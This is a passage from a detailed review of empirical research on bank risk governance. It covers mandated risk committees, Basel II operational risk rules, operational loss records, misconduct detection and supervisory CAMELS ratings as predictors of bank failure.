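Jiang and coauthors reached the opposite conclusion, that setting up a risk committee reduced bank risk, and more so when the committee had more members, more independent members and more meetings. They combined difference-in-differences with an instrumental variable. If that instrument is based on which banks the Act covered, their estimate also includes the Act's other effects on those banks, such as those of the stress tests. Studies of the whole Act have also produced conflicting results. Degl'Innocenti, Zhou and Zhou found that complex bank holding companies took more credit risk after it, and suggested that the banks' risk functions may have become weaker and less independent. The design of Balasubramanyan and colleagues is better suited to isolating the committee's effect, because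 their main control banks were also subject to the Act.

### Why a working committee need not lower risk

Stulz and colleagues argue that there was no reason to expect mandated committees to reduce risk, even if they did their job well. A bank makes money by taking risk, and in their theory some level of risk is best for its shareholders. The committee's job is to help the board reach that level, which may be above or below the bank's current level.

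It does this by checking the figures the board relies on. An audit committee can verify loan losses with established accounting rules, but no standard rules exist for estimating how much a derivatives desk could lose on a very bad day. Someone has to ask how the bank produces such estimates, whether they cover every important risk, and whether traders stay within their limits. This takes too long for the full board at a large, complex bank, but the audit committee can do it at a bank that mostly makes ordinary loans.

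Risk committees could be useful and still have no average effect on risk. Suppose two boards are each willing to lose up to $50 million in a bad year, and both have been told that their trading desk could lose $20 million. The first board distrusts the estimate and refuses to let the desk grow. Its new risk committee examines the model and finds it sound, so the board lets the desk double its positions, which raises the possible loss to $40 million. At the second bank, the new committee discovers that the desk could actually lose $70 million, so the board has it cut its positions until the possible loss is $50 million. A study of average risk would find no effect, because risk rose by $20 million at one bank and fell by $20 million at the other.

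Risk committees also have drawbacks. Directors who are not on the committee may stop paying attention to risk, and time spent on risk leaves less for other subjects. Boards that care about shareholders would therefore set up a committee only where the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, so requiring the remaining banks to have one should achieve little.

The pattern of adoption before the Act mostly fits this account. In 2006, banks were more likely to have a committee if they were larger, were more complex, or had less capital to absorb mistakes. But in the fullest version of the analysis, banks were less likely to have one if more of their directors had joined under the current chief executive, which suggests that some chief executives may have been avoiding scrutiny.

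In the working-paper version of their study, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2022) wrote that a mandated risk committee would reduce risk if managers wanted to take more risk than shareholders did and had been powerful enough to block a committee until the law required one. They thought this combination was rare because powerful executives often prefer a quiet life and take too little risk. A committee could also reduce risk if supervisors used it to press for caution.

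The theory is hard to refute with data on risk, because it allows risk to rise, fall or stay the same. It is also about what benefits shareholders, whereas Congress wanted to protect the financial system, and a committee could serve shareholders perfectly without doing that. The researchers disclose ties to the industry. When the working paper came out, Rohan Williamson chaired a bank's board, René Stulz consulted for financial institutions, and James Tompkins had done consulting and expert witness work in banking.

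### Voluntary and mandated adopters

Stulz and colleagues tested the theory in two ways. They first looked at the financial crisis, before any mandate existed. In 2006, 24 of the 61 banks in their sample with more than $10 billion in assets had a risk committee. In 2007 and 2008, these banks did no better than the others on volatility, tail risk, bad loans, loan losses, stock returns or return on equity, and their return on assets was lower. Committees with more risk expertise made no difference either. The test is weak because it uses eleven explanatory variables with only 77 annual observations from two years. Its result is consistent with that of Aebi and colleagues, who found that having a committee did not help in the crisis.

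The second test covers 2003 to 2018 and compares each large bank before and after it set up a committee. Banks that did so before 2010 count as voluntary adopters, and those that did so in 2010 or later count as mandated adopters. The test uses eight measures of risk and performance, including nonperforming loans and the Sharpe ratio. Nonperforming loans are loans on which borrowers have fallen behind. The Sharpe ratio is a stock's return above the risk-free interest rate, divided by its volatility, which gives the return per unit of risk. The table lists the significant results.

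| | Voluntary adopters (before 2010) | Mandated adopters (2010 or later) |
|---|---|---|
| After introducing a committee | Lower tail risk, higher volatility, lower return on equity, lower stock returns | No significant change on any measure |
| With more risk expertise on the committee | Fewer nonperforming loans, higher Sharpe ratio | More loan losses, higher return on assets and on equity |

The results for banks that had to make changes to comply with the law confirm the earlier finding that requiring a risk committee did not reduce risk. Both studies covered many of the same large US banks over nearly the same years, so this is not an independent replication.

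The results for voluntary adopters are harder to interpret. Losses on their worst days became smaller, but their share prices became more volatile overall and their returns fell, so the abstract's description of them as having lower risk is only partly supported. The evidence on expertise is better. Among voluntary adopters, going from a committee with no risk experts to one where half the members were experts was associated with a fall in nonperforming loans of 0.25% of assets. That is large compared with the 2006 average of 0.5% for banks with a committee.

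The definition of an expert is loose, though. A member qualifies by having served on another firm's risk committee or as its finance chief or treasurer, or just by having an MBA. At banks that the law required to adopt a committee, the same kind of expertise was associated with higher loan losses. If expertise itself prevented bad loans, losses should have been lower at both mandated and voluntary adopters. It seems more likely that banks which voluntarily recruited experts were already serious about managing risk, or that experts only help where the board wants to listen. These data can't separate the two explanations, because voluntary adopters chose both whether to have a committee and when.

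Under either explanation, we cannot predict the effect of a mandate from the good record of voluntary adopters. A voluntary committee with real expertise could still be a useful sign of a safer bank, although the researchers did not test this at banks outside their sample.

### What committee chairs say they do

Mandated adopters may also have become no safer because their committees existed only for show. To investigate, Stulz and colleagues interviewed the chairs of 19 risk committees in 2017, 14 of them at banks. The interviews averaged more than two hours.

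The chairs described active committees. All 18 who answered a question about their main contact at the firm named the CRO, and most said they spoke with the CRO both in person and by phone. None described interference from the chief executive. One said that the risk committee looks ahead for hazards while the audit committee looks back. No chair wanted to return the work to the audit committee if the mandate ended, even on boards that had created their risk committee because of the Act.

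The researchers overstate their evidence when they conclude that the interviews refute the idea that committees rubber-stamp whatever management proposes. The 19 chairs, who came from a list of 203 firms, were describing their own work and may have been prouder of their committees than those who did not take part. Asked how often the committee disagreed with management on risk policy, they gave an average of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. That average is consistent with committees settling problems early with a competent CRO, but also with committees approving everything.

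The committee chairs said regulatory issues took up an average of 54% of meeting time. These included preparing for an examination, dealing with the findings of the last one, and reviewing stress tests. Some chairs met their supervisors once or twice a year to make sure the committee was covering the right subjects. One said of the regulator, "I don't ever surprise him or ever embarrass him."

Stulz and colleagues argue that these duties limit the time left for other monitoring. This is plausible, but their evidence is less clear. They had two language models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the 14 bank transcripts and answer set questions about each. On average, the models judged regulatory tasks time-consuming in 82% of the transcripts with a clear answer. When asked whether the committee had enough time to discuss new or developing issues, one model answered yes for 38% of them and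 the other for 75%. The researchers themselves judged that the burden varied widely and was worst at banks subject to stress tests.

If regulatory work crowds out other monitoring, mandated committees could be busy and well documented but not much help in spotting new dangers. Some of that work may still be useful, since an examiner's finding can be a problem the committee ought to discuss. The interviews do not show how much of the 54% was useful in this way.

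Balasubramanyan and colleagues also counted how often the word "risk" appeared in banks' filings, and the average rose from 170 mentions in 2005 to 322 in 2015. The mandate had no significant effect on this number. Mentions rose about as much at banks that already had committees as at those that had to create one.

### A rule that went with lower losses

The most encouraging evidence that requirements can work comes from a different kind of rule. Basel II, the Basel Committee's second international agreement on bank capital, introduced a requirement that banks hold capital specifically against operational losses. From 2007, the requirement applied to all banks in Europe but only to a small number of very large banks in the US.

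Conlon, Huan and Ongena (2020), in *Operational Risk Capital*, compared operational losses from 2000 to 2015 at 69 European banks with those at 67 US banks that the rule did not cover. They used a commercial database of losses above $100,000, compiled from news reports, court records and company filings. After 2007, losses in the European group fell by up to 90% relative to similar US banks.

Banks could calculate the required capital in three ways. The basic method set it as a share of total revenue and had no governance conditions. To use either of the other two, a bank had to satisfy its supervisor that its board and senior managers were actively involved in overseeing operational risk, that its system for managing that risk was sound and in use, and that the system had enough resources. The percentages in the table are converted from the researchers' estimates for banks with reported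 losses.

| Method | What the capital requirement depends on | Supervisor must approve governance? | Estimated change in losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic indicator | Total revenue | No | −58%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Standardised | Revenue of each business line | Yes | −87% |
| Advanced measurement | The bank's own model of future losses | Yes | −87% |

A bank using the standardised method did not reduce its capital requirement by losing less money, because the requirement depended on revenue, so the incentive to save capital can't explain why its losses fell. Conlon and colleagues attribute the fall to the governance conditions that both of the stricter methods shared. They also found that internal losses, such as staff fraud and misconduct toward clients, fell significantly but losses from external fraud and damage to buildings did not, as we would expect if better internal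 controls were responsible.

However, banks chose their own method, and those that applied for a stricter one may already have been improving their controls. The difference between the methods is also less certain than it appears in the table, because the estimate for the basic method is so imprecise that its true effect could be as large as the others. The difference became much clearer when the researchers included the many bank-years with no reported loss, and banks using the basic method then showed no sign of a reduction.

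A 90% reduction is also suspiciously large for a change in rules. Several features of the study could exaggerate it:

- **Few early losses.** Only 163 of the 710 annual observations with a reported loss date from before 2007, and just nine from 2000. This makes it hard to tell whether the two groups were really on the same path before the rule.
- **Different legal systems.** US authorities and private plaintiffs extracted huge settlements from banks after the crisis. The researchers tried removing legal costs, and also losses from the crisis years, and still found a reduction.
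- **Missing failures.** They dropped banks that did not survive the crisis, which are the ones whose controls may have failed most badly.
- **Public records only.** A change in what newspapers and courts reveal would look like a change in losses. The researchers did control for how often the *Financial Times* mentioned each bank.

The estimate also describes proportional changes in a bank's annual losses, so it does not mean that banks' total losses fell by 90%. A few very large losses account for most of that total. The average annual loss in the data was $331 million, but the median was under $9 million.

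A revised version of *Basel II and Operational Risk* (Ongena, Conlon and Huan, 2020) presents the results as evidence that capital requirements, supervisory review and public disclosure work together. Because Basel II changed several things at once, the study can't show what governance conditions would achieve alone. But it has a great advantage over the Dodd-Frank studies because it measures actual losses from failed processes and misconduct. It also suggests why the European rule might have worked better than the US one. A US bank could meet the committee requirement by having the right kind of committee, whereas a European bank using a stricter method had to persuade a supervisor that its system worked. No study has compared the two kinds of requirement directly.

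### When Congress relaxed the rules

If the mandates had been keeping banks safe, relaxing them should have made banks riskier. The 2018 law that raised the threshold for committees also relaxed other rules for banks with $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022), in *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk*, compared these banks with those that had $10 billion to $50 billion, from 2015 to early 2020. After the law passed, the larger banks shifted toward riskier assets, their profits rose, and their compliance costs fell.

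This shows that lighter regulation went with more risk, but it is weak evidence about risk governance. The law removed or loosened the CRO requirement together with rules on stress tests, capital planning, liquidity and plans for winding up a failed bank. Any of these changes could have caused the increase in risk, and rules on capital and liquidity restrict risk far more directly than the CRO requirement does.

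The comparison is even less informative for committees. It uses banks between $10 billion and $50 billion as the group the law did not affect, but the law released those banks from the committee requirement and kept it for banks above $50 billion. And if other chairs felt as those in the interviews did, few boards would have abolished their committees anyway.

An earlier version of the study, Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz's *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*, did look at governance directly. It split the banks by a commercial score for the overall quality of their corporate governance and found that risk rose less after the law at banks with higher scores. This suggests that a bank's own governance may matter more when outside rules are weaker. But, as with Ellul and Yerramilli's index, a cautious culture could explain both the high scores and the smaller rise in risk.

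## What records of operational losses and misconduct show

The US studies of risk committees and CROs judged banks mostly by their share prices, bad loans and profits. Records of operational losses and enforcement actions are closer to what risk governance is supposed to prevent, such as fraud, botched transactions and mistreated customers. A bank's past losses predict its future losses far better than Ellul and Yerramilli's Risk Management Index (RMI) does. Banks that grow fast or expand into new lines of business also tend to have higher losses. Studies of boards disagree with one another. All this evidence is limited to failures that somebody noticed.

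### Past losses as a predictor

Curti and Migueis used the confidential loss records that large banks submit to the Federal Reserve for its stress tests. The data cover 300,549 losses of at least $20,000 each at 38 bank holding companies from 2000 to 2017. Most of the $230 billion lost came from failures toward clients and in business practices. Curti and Migueis tested whether a company's losses over the past year help to predict its losses in the next quarter, using an equation of this form:

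log(next quarter's losses) = a + b × log(average quarterly losses over the past year) + c × log(assets) + other controls + error

The other controls include stock volatility and how long the company had been in the Federal Reserve's annual capital review. Losses appear as logarithms on both sides of the equation, so the estimate of 0.51 for *b* means that a company whose past losses are 1% higher is predicted to have losses about 0.5% higher next quarter. If its past losses are twice as high, its predicted losses are about 42% higher (2^0.51 ≈ 1.42).

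Curti and Migueis got better predictions when they split past losses into the number of events and their average size. In their estimate, predicted losses rise in proportion to the number of events raised to the power 0.85. The median company had 68 losses a quarter. A similar company with 136 would have predicted losses about 1.8 times as high (2^0.85), so if the first company can expect to lose $12 million next quarter, the second should expect to lose about $21.6 million.

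The average size of past losses matters much less. Curti and Migueis interpret its estimate of 0.39 as a 0.39% rise in future losses for each 1% rise in average size. But they added 1 to the average size, measured in millions of dollars, before taking the logarithm. The median company's average loss was about $0.2 million, so doubling it raises that company's predicted losses by only about 6%. The number of losses is probably the better predictor because it stays fairly steady from year to year, whereas one lawsuit can greatly change the average size.

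Curti and Migueis's explanation that past losses reflect a bank's controls and risk culture fits well with their finding that past damage to buildings and other physical assets did not predict a company's future losses from such damage. Events such as floods can cause this damage, and we would not expect them to result from weak controls.

The estimates for different types of loss fit a cultural explanation less well. They were highest for external fraud (0.79) and much lower for internal fraud (0.34) and for failures toward clients and in business practices (0.33), where I would expect culture to matter most. A bank with a large credit card business loses money to card thieves every quarter, however well its managers run it. Past losses may therefore partly reflect what business a bank is in, and the control for its mix of income captures that only roughly.

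Bank fixed effects remove any permanent difference of this kind. When Curti and Migueis added them, along with time fixed effects, the estimate for total past losses fell from 0.51 to 0.18, and average loss size no longer predicted later losses. The estimate for the number of losses changed little, from 0.85 to 0.78. So a company that has more losses than is usual for it can expect to lose more in the next quarter too. Worsening controls or a growing card business could explain this.

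Frequent losses also predict very bad quarters. Curti and Migueis estimated the level that a company's losses exceed in only one quarter out of 20, and found that it was 0.89% higher for each 1% increase in the number of past losses. Most recorded losses are small, so records of small losses seem to help predict large ones. Losses at other companies help too. A 1% rise in the industry's average losses went with a 0.23% rise at a given company, even after controlling for that company's own past losses.

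Curti and Migueis fitted and judged their models on the same data, so their results don't show how well past losses would forecast losses in years outside the sample. Past losses may also predict future ones only at the biggest banks. Curti, Frame and Mihov (2020), in *Are the Largest Banking Organizations Operationally More Risky?*, used nearly the same data and found that past losses were followed by more losses at the largest companies but generally by fewer at the smaller ones. They suggest that size makes it harder to get rid of risky practices. A smaller bank may be able to fix a problem in a year, in which case a bad loss history would be misleading.

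### How the risk index and supervisory findings compare

Curti and Migueis then tested two measures of risk management against past losses: the RMI and the number of open supervisory findings about operational risk.

They compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each extra variable. The formula is

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

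where *k* is the number of quantities the model estimates, *n* is the number of observations and *L* is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. A lower BIC is better. With 530 observations, each extra variable costs ln(530), or about 6.3 points, so a useless variable will usually make the score worse. By the convention Curti and Migueis follow, a difference of more than six points is strong evidence for the better model.

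The table shows the improvement over a model with only the basic controls. The two columns use different samples because the RMI data end in 2013 and cover fewer companies.

| Added to the basic controls | RMI sample (530 observations) | Supervisory findings sample (1,046 observations) |
|---|---|---|
| RMI or supervisory findings alone | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| Number and average size of past losses | 144.2 | 385.9 |
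| Both | 138.4 | 392.7 |

The RMI adds almost nothing. Including it improves the BIC by 1.5 points, which corresponds to odds of only about two to one in its favour, and its estimated effect is not statistically significant. Once past losses are in the model, adding the RMI makes the BIC 5.8 points worse, because the small improvement in fit is less than the penalty for an extra variable.

Supervisory findings do somewhat better. Companies with more open findings had higher losses later, and adding the findings to a model that already includes past losses improves it by about 6.9 points. Examiners therefore seem to notice something that the loss history misses, but the improvement is small compared with the 386 points from past losses.

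The comparison is somewhat biased against the RMI. Past and future losses come from the same company's recording system, so a company that logs every small mishap will have a long list in both periods, even if it is no worse run than its peers. Recording habits can't fully explain why past losses predict future ones, since the number of losses also predicts the worst quarters, which usually involve losses too large to leave out. The companies in the RMI sample also averaged a score of 1.01, against 0.60 in Ellul and Yerramilli's own data, so the test mostly compared companies that already had fairly strong risk functions.

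The BIC gains are also weaker evidence than they look, because the formula treats every quarter as separate evidence although a company's controls change little from one quarter to the next. Supervisory findings alone pass the six-point threshold, but they are not statistically significant in a test that allows for this overlap. Curti and Migueis may also have misdescribed the second comparison. They state that it gives each company its own baseline, but in their main sample, adding those baselines cut the gain from past losses from 394 points to 87, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of 386 here.

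Ellul and Yerramilli's finding that high-scoring banks had smaller extreme stock losses may still be right, because stock prices and operational losses measure different things. But an insurer who could ask a bank for only its organisation chart or its incident log should ask for the log, although banks may record less once the log affects their premiums.

### Growth and complexity

How a bank runs its business may also predict its losses. In *Haste Makes Waste*, Frame, McLemore and Mihov (2020) used a later version of the same supervisory data, with 376,443 losses from 2001 to 2018, to relate each company's asset growth over the past year to its operational losses in the next quarter. They measured losses per dollar of assets so that larger companies would not look worse just for being large.

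A company that grew one standard deviation faster lost about $57 more per quarter for every $1 million of assets, an increase of 23.8%. For a company with $500 billion in assets, that is almost $29 million a quarter. Mergers and internal growth were both associated with higher losses, which again came mainly from failures in dealings with clients and in business practices. Companies that had grown faster before the 2007–2009 crisis also had worse operational losses during it.

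Growth could plausibly lead to operational losses in several ways. Ambitious sales targets can push staff to sell unsuitable products, managers can lose track of what a larger workforce is doing, and merged banks have to join computer systems that weren't designed to work together. Frame and colleagues give the example of Wells Fargo, whose staff opened as many as 2.1 million accounts without customers' knowledge as part of an aggressive drive for growth. Wells Fargo also had the highest average RMI in Ellul and Yerramilli's data for 2005 and 2006. One bank can't settle the matter, but it illustrates how a company can have a senior CRO and an active risk committee alongside a sales operation that produces misconduct.

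Growth might not cause the losses, since a reckless chief executive could both expand quickly and neglect controls. To address this, Frame and colleagues used employee growth at similar companies as an instrumental variable. This instrument has much the same weakness as Ellul and Yerramilli's. A boom that leads a company's peers to hire could also loosen standards throughout the industry, which would raise the company's losses whether or not the company itself grew.

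The evidence on complexity comes from the loosening of tight limits on US banks' activities outside traditional banking, such as underwriting securities. Regulators began to relax the limits in 1996, and Congress removed most of them in 1999. Chernobai, Ozdagli and Wang, in *Business Complexity and Risk Management*, used difference-in-differences to compare banks that had been pressing against the limits with banks that had not, and with financial firms the limits had never covered. Operational losses became more frequent and larger at the banks that had been pressing against the limits.

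At the same time, those banks' performance typically improved on measures such as return on assets and market value relative to book value, so the expansion would have looked like a success on profits and valuations alone. The design is stronger than a direct comparison of complex and simple banks, because no single bank chose when the law would change. Some doubt remains, since the affected banks had chosen to enter those businesses earlier and may have been more willing to take risks in other ways.

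Larger banks also tend to lose more per dollar of assets. Curti and colleagues found that a company with 1% more assets had 1.2% higher losses. At that rate, a company twice as large would lose about 2.3 times as much, or about 15% more per dollar of assets. Large banks are supposed to have the best risk departments and get the most attention from supervisors, but any benefit from these did not offset the effects of scale.

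These studies did not test growth and complexity against committees and CROs, so the comparison with documented governance is indirect. Still, growth had a clear relationship with operational losses, and the RMI did not. A bank can also embellish a committee charter much more easily than its growth.

### Boards, pay and losses that became public

Researchers without access to supervisory data have studied losses that became public. *The Determinants of Operational Risk in U.S. Financial Institutions* (Chernobai, Jorion and Yu, 2011) uses a commercial database compiled from court records, regulators' announcements and news reports for 1980 to 2005. The researchers concluded that most of the losses could be traced to a breakdown of internal control. The firms that suffered them tended to be younger and more complex, with higher credit risk. Their managers had more protection against takeovers,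 and their chief executives had more stock options and larger bonuses relative to salary.

The finding about internal control does not establish how much a weak control raises the chance of a loss. The database lists the factors that contributed to each loss, but these lists were compiled afterward, when it is nearly always possible to name a control that should have prevented the loss. Nobody compiled a similar list for firms that had equally weak controls and avoided losses.

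*The Determinants of Operational Risk in Financial Institutions* (Chernobai, Jorion and Yu, 2009), an earlier version of the work presented at a Federal Reserve conference, gives more detail on the tests of governance. It compares 23 firms that had losses with 242 that had none. Firms where shareholders had weaker rights were more likely to have losses, and firms with more auditors on the board were less likely to have frauds. The share of independent directors made no significant difference, but with only 23 firms that had losses, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

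The test of chief executives' pay was much larger, with 533 annual observations from firms with losses and 1,527 from firms without. Of the pay measures, a high bonus relative to salary was most clearly associated with losses. This result is more useful for assessing a bank, because pay is public and the bank can't easily change it for show.

Other studies did link independent directors to failures, but in opposite directions. Wang and Hsu (2013), in *Board composition and operational risk events of financial institutions*, studied events from 1996 to 2010 and found that firms with a higher share of independent directors were less likely to suffer fraud or fail their clients. Hsu and Wang (2014), in *Exploring the Association between Board Structure and Information Security Breaches*, found that firms with more independent directors tended to have more security breaches. Variety in directors'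 ages seemed to hamper monitoring in the 2013 study but was associated with fewer breaches in the 2014 study.

Independent directors may be good at questioning sales practices but poor at questioning network security. Alternatively, firms with independent boards may disclose breaches that other firms do not. These explanations have opposite implications for whether such boards are useful, and the two sets of results are not enough to distinguish between them.

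Bangor University's *Stricter oversight needed as financial misconduct drives risk-taking in banking* (2025) reports that banks referred to the authorities for misconduct were more likely to pursue risky strategies and speculative lending. Larger and more independent boards often reduced this tendency, but less so where the chief executive had extensive power. Differences in chief executive power may help explain why simple counts of independent directors give such inconsistent results.

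### When better detection looks like more failure

All these studies count recorded failures, so the detection effect can distort their results. Chernobai, Jorion and Yu (2008), in *The Determinants of Operational Losses*, set out the problem formally in an early version of their work:

recorded failures = true failures × the chance that a failure gets recorded

Suppose a bank has 10 incidents of misconduct a year and catches 30% of them, so it records 3. It then appoints a capable CRO and sets up a hotline for staff to report problems. Incidents fall to 6 a year, but the bank now catches 80% of them, so it records about 5.

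| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 10 | 6 | −40% |
| Share detected | 30% | 80% | |
| Recorded incidents | 3 | 4.8 | +60% |
| Undetected incidents | 7 | 1.2 | −83% |

The bank has improved on every count that matters, but a study of recorded incidents would conclude that the reform made things worse. With 6 actual incidents, the recorded number would have fallen below 3 only if detection had stayed below 50%. Such a study could just as easily make the opposite error, because a bank that disbands its investigations team will soon record fewer incidents even if no fewer occur.

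Chernobai and colleagues found that the great majority of reports of public losses came from third parties, such as regulators, courts and affected customers. Firms therefore had little choice about disclosure, which reduces the worry that well-run firms simply disclose more. But outsiders watch some firms more closely than others. Large banks attract more journalists and more lawsuits, so part of their apparent excess of losses may reflect this extra attention.

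Nguyen, Hagendorff and Eshraghi (2016), in *Can Bank Boards Prevent Misconduct?*, tried to separate the two factors using data on 533 US banks and 244 enforcement actions between 2000 and 2013. They measured a board's quality mainly by the share of directors who had joined before the current chief executive took office. They reasoned that directors who owe their seats to the chief executive will hesitate to challenge that person, even if they count as independent under the usual rules.

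They used a bivariate probit, which estimates two equations at once, one for whether a bank commits misconduct and one for whether misconduct is caught. The data include only misconduct that was caught. To separate the equations, the researchers needed factors that affect one and not the other. For detection they used surprises such as a sudden fall in profits or an unusually bad stock return. These draw regulators' attention, but executives could not have foreseen them when they decided whether to break the rules.

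A bank whose directors had all joined before the chief executive was 27% less likely to commit misconduct than one whose directors had all joined afterwards, and 35% more likely to be caught if it did. Banks whose boards had more connections to directors at other firms, which the researchers took as a sign that the boards could give better advice, were also somewhat less likely to commit misconduct and somewhat more likely to be caught. After a case came to light, boards with more directors who had joined before the chief executive cut the chief executive's pay by more. The share of independent directors and the number with financial expertise had little or no effect.

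If the 27% and the 35% are relative changes, they almost cancel out. The better bank would have 0.73 × 1.35, or 99%, of the other bank's recorded cases despite committing about a quarter less misconduct, so a count of enforcement actions would show almost no difference between them. But Nguyen and colleagues also report that their result holds in an ordinary regression on recorded cases, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. I trust the direction of the two effects more than their size.

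The study also does not fully separate committing violations from detecting them. Some of the enforcement actions were "prompt corrective actions", which regulators impose on banks with too little capital. A sudden fall in profits can cause a capital shortage, so in these cases the surprise helped create the violation as well as draw attention to it. The results were similar using only the years before 2008, which makes it less likely that the capital shortages of the crisis explain them.

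They also used an instrumental variable based on the distance from a bank's headquarters to an airport and its county's population, because remote banks struggle to recruit and keep good directors. But remote banks also lend to different kinds of borrowers, which could affect their chance of an enforcement action regardless of the quality of their directors.

In *Bank boards and professional misconduct* (2016), the same researchers noted that around half of Wells Fargo's directors had joined under its chief executive at the time, which they called not unusual. The average in their sample was 46%, so this measure would not have singled out the bank.

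### Late discovery and very large losses

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2023), in *Operational and Cyber Risks in the Financial Sector*, found that banks took more than a year on average to discover a loss and enter it in their accounts. Their data, described in the working paper of the same title, cover more than 700,000 losses at 74 large banks worldwide between 2002 and 2017. Losses from improper business practices and internal fraud, where governance should matter most, took longer to discover than other types. In the public data that Chernobai, Ozdagli and Wang used, the average gap between the start of an event and the loss was about four years.

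These delays make it hard to date the effect of any reform. Operational losses surged after the financial crisis, but Aldasoro and colleagues attribute much of the surge to improper practices at large banks before the crisis. A bank that appointed a CRO in 2009 could therefore have reported heavy losses in the following years from conduct that predated the appointment.

Delays in discovering losses can also make recent reforms look more effective than they were. If researchers date losses by when they began, the last years of any dataset will be missing losses that nobody has found yet. In the 2009 version of their work, Chernobai, Jorion and Yu found fewer losses once the Basel II capital rules were on the way. Their data stopped in 2005, so some of that decline could be due to losses that had not yet been discovered.

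The same issue affects Curti and Migueis's forecasts. They dated losses by when they began, so "last year's losses" in their main equation include some that nobody knew about at the time and that a supervisor could not have used. They repeated the analysis using the dates on which banks recorded the losses in their accounts, and the results held, with estimates of 0.53 for total past losses and 0.80 for the number of events. This version is closer to a real forecast, although one long lawsuit can produce charges in several quarters and so make losses look more persistent than the underlying failures are.

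A bank's average detection delay can rise without the bank getting worse at detection. ORX's *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty* reported that, in data banks pool through the industry association, regions where the number of events had risen also took more days to detect them. Fraud may have been overwhelming the banks' controls, or investigators may have been working through old cases, which would raise both the number of recorded events and the average delay.

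Aldasoro and colleagues found lower operational losses where supervision was stronger. Better detection can't explain this result, because strict supervisors should uncover more losses, which would raise recorded losses. But countries with strict supervisors may differ in other ways, such as how often customers sue, so the result is still only an association.

Public data also leave out many losses. Chernobai and colleagues cite an estimate that publicly announced losses came to more than $15 billion a year in the 1980s and 1990s, and that the true figure could be ten times as high. Curti and Migueis studied more than 300,000 losses from 38 companies, whereas Chernobai, Jorion and Yu's 2011 study used 2,426 publicly reported losses from the whole US financial industry. The public sample's tilt toward large losses is acceptable in a study of disasters, but the sample can't show whether a reform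 reduced the everyday failures that may come before them.

Finally, the few enormous losses that make up most of the total are hard to handle statistically. In Curti and Migueis's data, the standard deviation of quarterly losses was about $1.3 billion, seven times the average. Using logarithms stops the largest cases from dominating the estimates, but it also changes what the estimates are about. Take two invented banks over five years, or 20 quarters:

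| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quarters | $12 million in all 20 | $6 million in 19 |
| Exceptional quarter | None | $1 billion |
| Total losses | $240 million | $1,114 million |
| Typical quarter, using the average of logs | $12 million | $8 million |

Bank B lost more than four times as much, but it looks safer in a regression that uses logarithms. In a regression that uses dollar amounts, the result depends almost entirely on whether the sample includes Bank B's worst quarter. The estimates for very bad quarters avoid part of this problem, but a level that losses exceed once in 20 quarters is still far below a loss that destroys a bank. Even 300,000 records contain few losses that large, so the evidence is stronger for routine failures than for the rare ones that boards and supervisors fear most.

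## Supervisors' ratings, examination findings and internal-control reports

The overall ratings that US supervisors give banks predict failure very accurately over the following year, but a few figures from banks' published accounts predict it better further ahead. Bank examiners can read files that outside researchers never see, so their opinion of a bank ought to be a better guide to its governance than a count of committee meetings. It is unclear, however, how much of the ratings' success comes from judging governance, because they also reflect a bank's capital and losses, and the supervisors who give the worst ratings also decide when to close the bank.

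### How outsiders judge a bank

Most US banks have an on-site examination every 12 or 18 months. Examiners read documents, interview managers and check whether the bank follows its own policies. The average examination between 2000 and 2023 lasted 31 days (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025, *Supervising Failing Banks*). Permanent teams of supervisors monitor the largest banks all year.

Examiners finish by scoring the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on each part of CAMELS and giving it a composite rating on the same scale. The management score is the closest to governance, since it is supposed to reflect how well directors and managers identify, measure and control the bank's risks. The composite is not an average of the six scores, and a composite of 2 ("satisfactory") can generally include component scores as weak as 3, so a bank with doubtful management can still have a good overall rating. About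 a third of the large banks that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees scored 3 or worse on management, Insurance Journal (2024) reported. The OCC judged 11 of the 22 to have "insufficient" or "weak" management of operational risk, according to Capital Brief's *Half of large US banks have risk issues, regulatory ratings show*, which cited Bloomberg.

The Federal Reserve rates banks' parent companies under two systems, which *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) describes. Most companies get a composite rating from 1 to 5 that covers risk management, financial condition and the effect of nonbank subsidiaries. Since 2019, companies with at least $100 billion in assets have instead received separate ratings, in words rather than numbers, for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Under this second system, plentiful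 capital can't offset poor controls the way it can in a single composite.

Auditors have a narrower job. At larger banks, the external auditor gives an opinion on internal control over financial reporting, meaning the checks that keep the accounts accurate. A bank with a terrible lending strategy can still get a clean opinion if it records its loans correctly. Commercial governance scores are the judgement furthest from a bank's daily work, because the firms that sell them to investors build them mainly from public facts, such as the share of independent directors and the rules for shareholder votes.

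| Judgement | Who makes it | What they mainly look at | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELS rating | State and federal examiners | Internal files, loans, interviews | Confidential scores from 1 to 5 |
| Holding company rating | Federal Reserve examiners | The same, for the whole group | Confidential score, or verdicts in words for the largest |
| Matter Requiring Attention | Federal examiners | One particular weakness | Confidential demand for a fix |
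| Internal-control opinion | External auditor | Controls over the accounts | A formal opinion |
| Commercial governance score | A ratings firm | Mainly public filings | A score for investors |

### Ratings as forecasts of failure

Correia and colleagues had access to the confidential results of more than 200,000 examinations of commercial banks from 2000 to 2023. Around 550 of the roughly 10,000 banks failed in that period. The table shows ratings in an average quarter and in the period before a failure.

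| Composite rating | All banks | Within five years of failure | Within one year of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 6% | 1% |
| 2 | 57% | 46% | 6% |
| 3 | 7% | 12% | 6% |
| 4 | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| 5 | 1% | 24% | 70% |

In the year before a bank failed, 87% of its ratings were a 4 or a 5. Supervisors seldom miss a failure as they did with Silicon Valley Bank, which had a composite rating of 2. But about half the ratings in the five years before failure were a 1 or a 2, so the warning usually comes late. About 6% of banks rated 4 fail within three years, as do 30% of banks rated 5.

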